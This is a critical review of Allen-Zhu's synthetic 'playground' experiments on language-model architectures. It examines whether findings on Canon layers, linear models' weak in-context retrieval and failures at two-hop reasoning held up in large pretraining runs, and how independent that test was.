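At 1.3 billion parameters, the weakest linear model had already fallen to 72.5% with 500 tokens of unrelated text. Five names and years take up very little memory, so memory size does not explain the failures. A common long-context test, which hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in other text, did not reveal the problem. Every model found the number among 500 tokens at least 99.4% of the time, presumably because such a sentence stands out.

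A second test requires one more step. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. If Tom was born in 1962 and Eva in the same year as Tom, the model should answer 1962 for Eva. Choosing among the three stated years at random would give 33.3% accuracy. Without unrelated text, every model scored within five points of that except the two 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

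Neither test includes solved examples, so the models' failure to follow the link reliably concerns reasoning over stated facts. They might still learn the task from a few-shot prompt. Allen-Zhu tried other wordings, answer formats and attributes, and got similar results.

### Which predictions held

Part 4.2 includes a table of the playground's findings and their fate at larger scale. Its scores support most of the entries, with some reservations:

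| Finding in the playground | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in every matched pair |
| With Canon layers, reduced rotary encoding copes better with long texts | Held | Consistent, but the runs changed both at once |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Held for training loss, but not for benchmarks at 3 billion |
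| GLA with Canon layers matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Within noise | Held on the benchmark average |
| Linear models retrieve poorly from context | Visible, less clearly | Held |
| Linear models learn to follow chains more slowly | All models failed | Still untestable |

Mamba2 is another linear model, with a different rule for updating its memory. Allen-Zhu marks the third finding as confirmed at every size. At 3 billion parameters, however, Canon layers raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points for both Mamba2 and GLA5, and by 0.5 points for GDN2.

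The prediction that linear models would retrieve poorly was also fairly safe. Allen-Zhu notes that earlier work had proved that a fixed-size memory limits copying, and had found that an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 was poor at retrieving entries from a phone book. The estimate of tokens saved was new, as was the finding that two-hop questions remain so hard at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The playground also led to a further improvement to GLA and GDN, but Allen-Zhu has not published the runs comparing the improved versions with the originals.

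### Whether the playground is the better instrument

Allen-Zhu set out to check the synthetic playground against natural pretraining and came to think the playground was better for comparing architectures. A playground run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a large pretraining run. Architectures that differ by only a point or two after natural pretraining can also differ much more in the playground, with one reaching 90% accuracy and another 5%.

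A large gap in the playground is useful only if it matters for language, which can only be tested on natural text. When natural pretraining shows no difference, Allen-Zhu attributes this to the experiment not being sensitive enough. He was right about Canon layers, but if this explanation could always be used, no result on text could count against the playground. The prediction about chains of links can't currently be tested on text because nearly all the models perform at chance. A language model that had learned to follow links would make it testable.

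The playground predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size. An improvement that let models handle chains two to four times as long in the playground corresponded to a gain of about one point on the benchmark average. RegBench results also call for caution, because three unmodified architectures ranked in the opposite order on text.

The test was also not independent, because Allen-Zhu designed the playground, the Canon layers and the large runs. Part 4.1 first came out in May 2025, and a later version added the GDN experiments. That version already mentions preliminary results from the large runs, so it is unclear whether the GDN predictions preceded those results. Part 4.2 describes no design that did well in the playground and failed on text, so readers cannot estimate how often that happens.

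Other developers have since added short convolutions to two open models, with 975 billion and 535 billion parameters. This suggests interest, but to replicate the result, another group would have to train the same model with and without Canon layers. Allen-Zhu has published the code and training recipes, so a well-funded laboratory could repeat the smaller comparisons.

Even if the rankings always matched, the small and large models might work differently. For example, Canon layers might help in the playground by shortening the induction circuit but help on text by joining the pieces of split words. Part 4.1 gives some reason to doubt the simple induction explanation, since Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain on chains of links. The 16 transformers from the large runs are public, so researchers can test this explanation directly. If Canon layers take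 over the local copying step, models with them should have fewer heads that attend to the previous token, and removing the Canon layers' contribution should disable those models' induction heads.

### Adding controlled data to natural text

Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of in-context reasoning, such as simple two-hop questions, in pretraining data from early on. None of the 64 runs tried this. Yang and colleagues' synthetic documents taught a model to combine word endings, but the skill carried over only to tasks with the same structure. Training on two-hop questions about birth years might likewise help a model answer only questions of that kind. A fair trial would add several kinds of linked facts to the training text and test the model on a kind it had never seen, with the links phrased in a new way.
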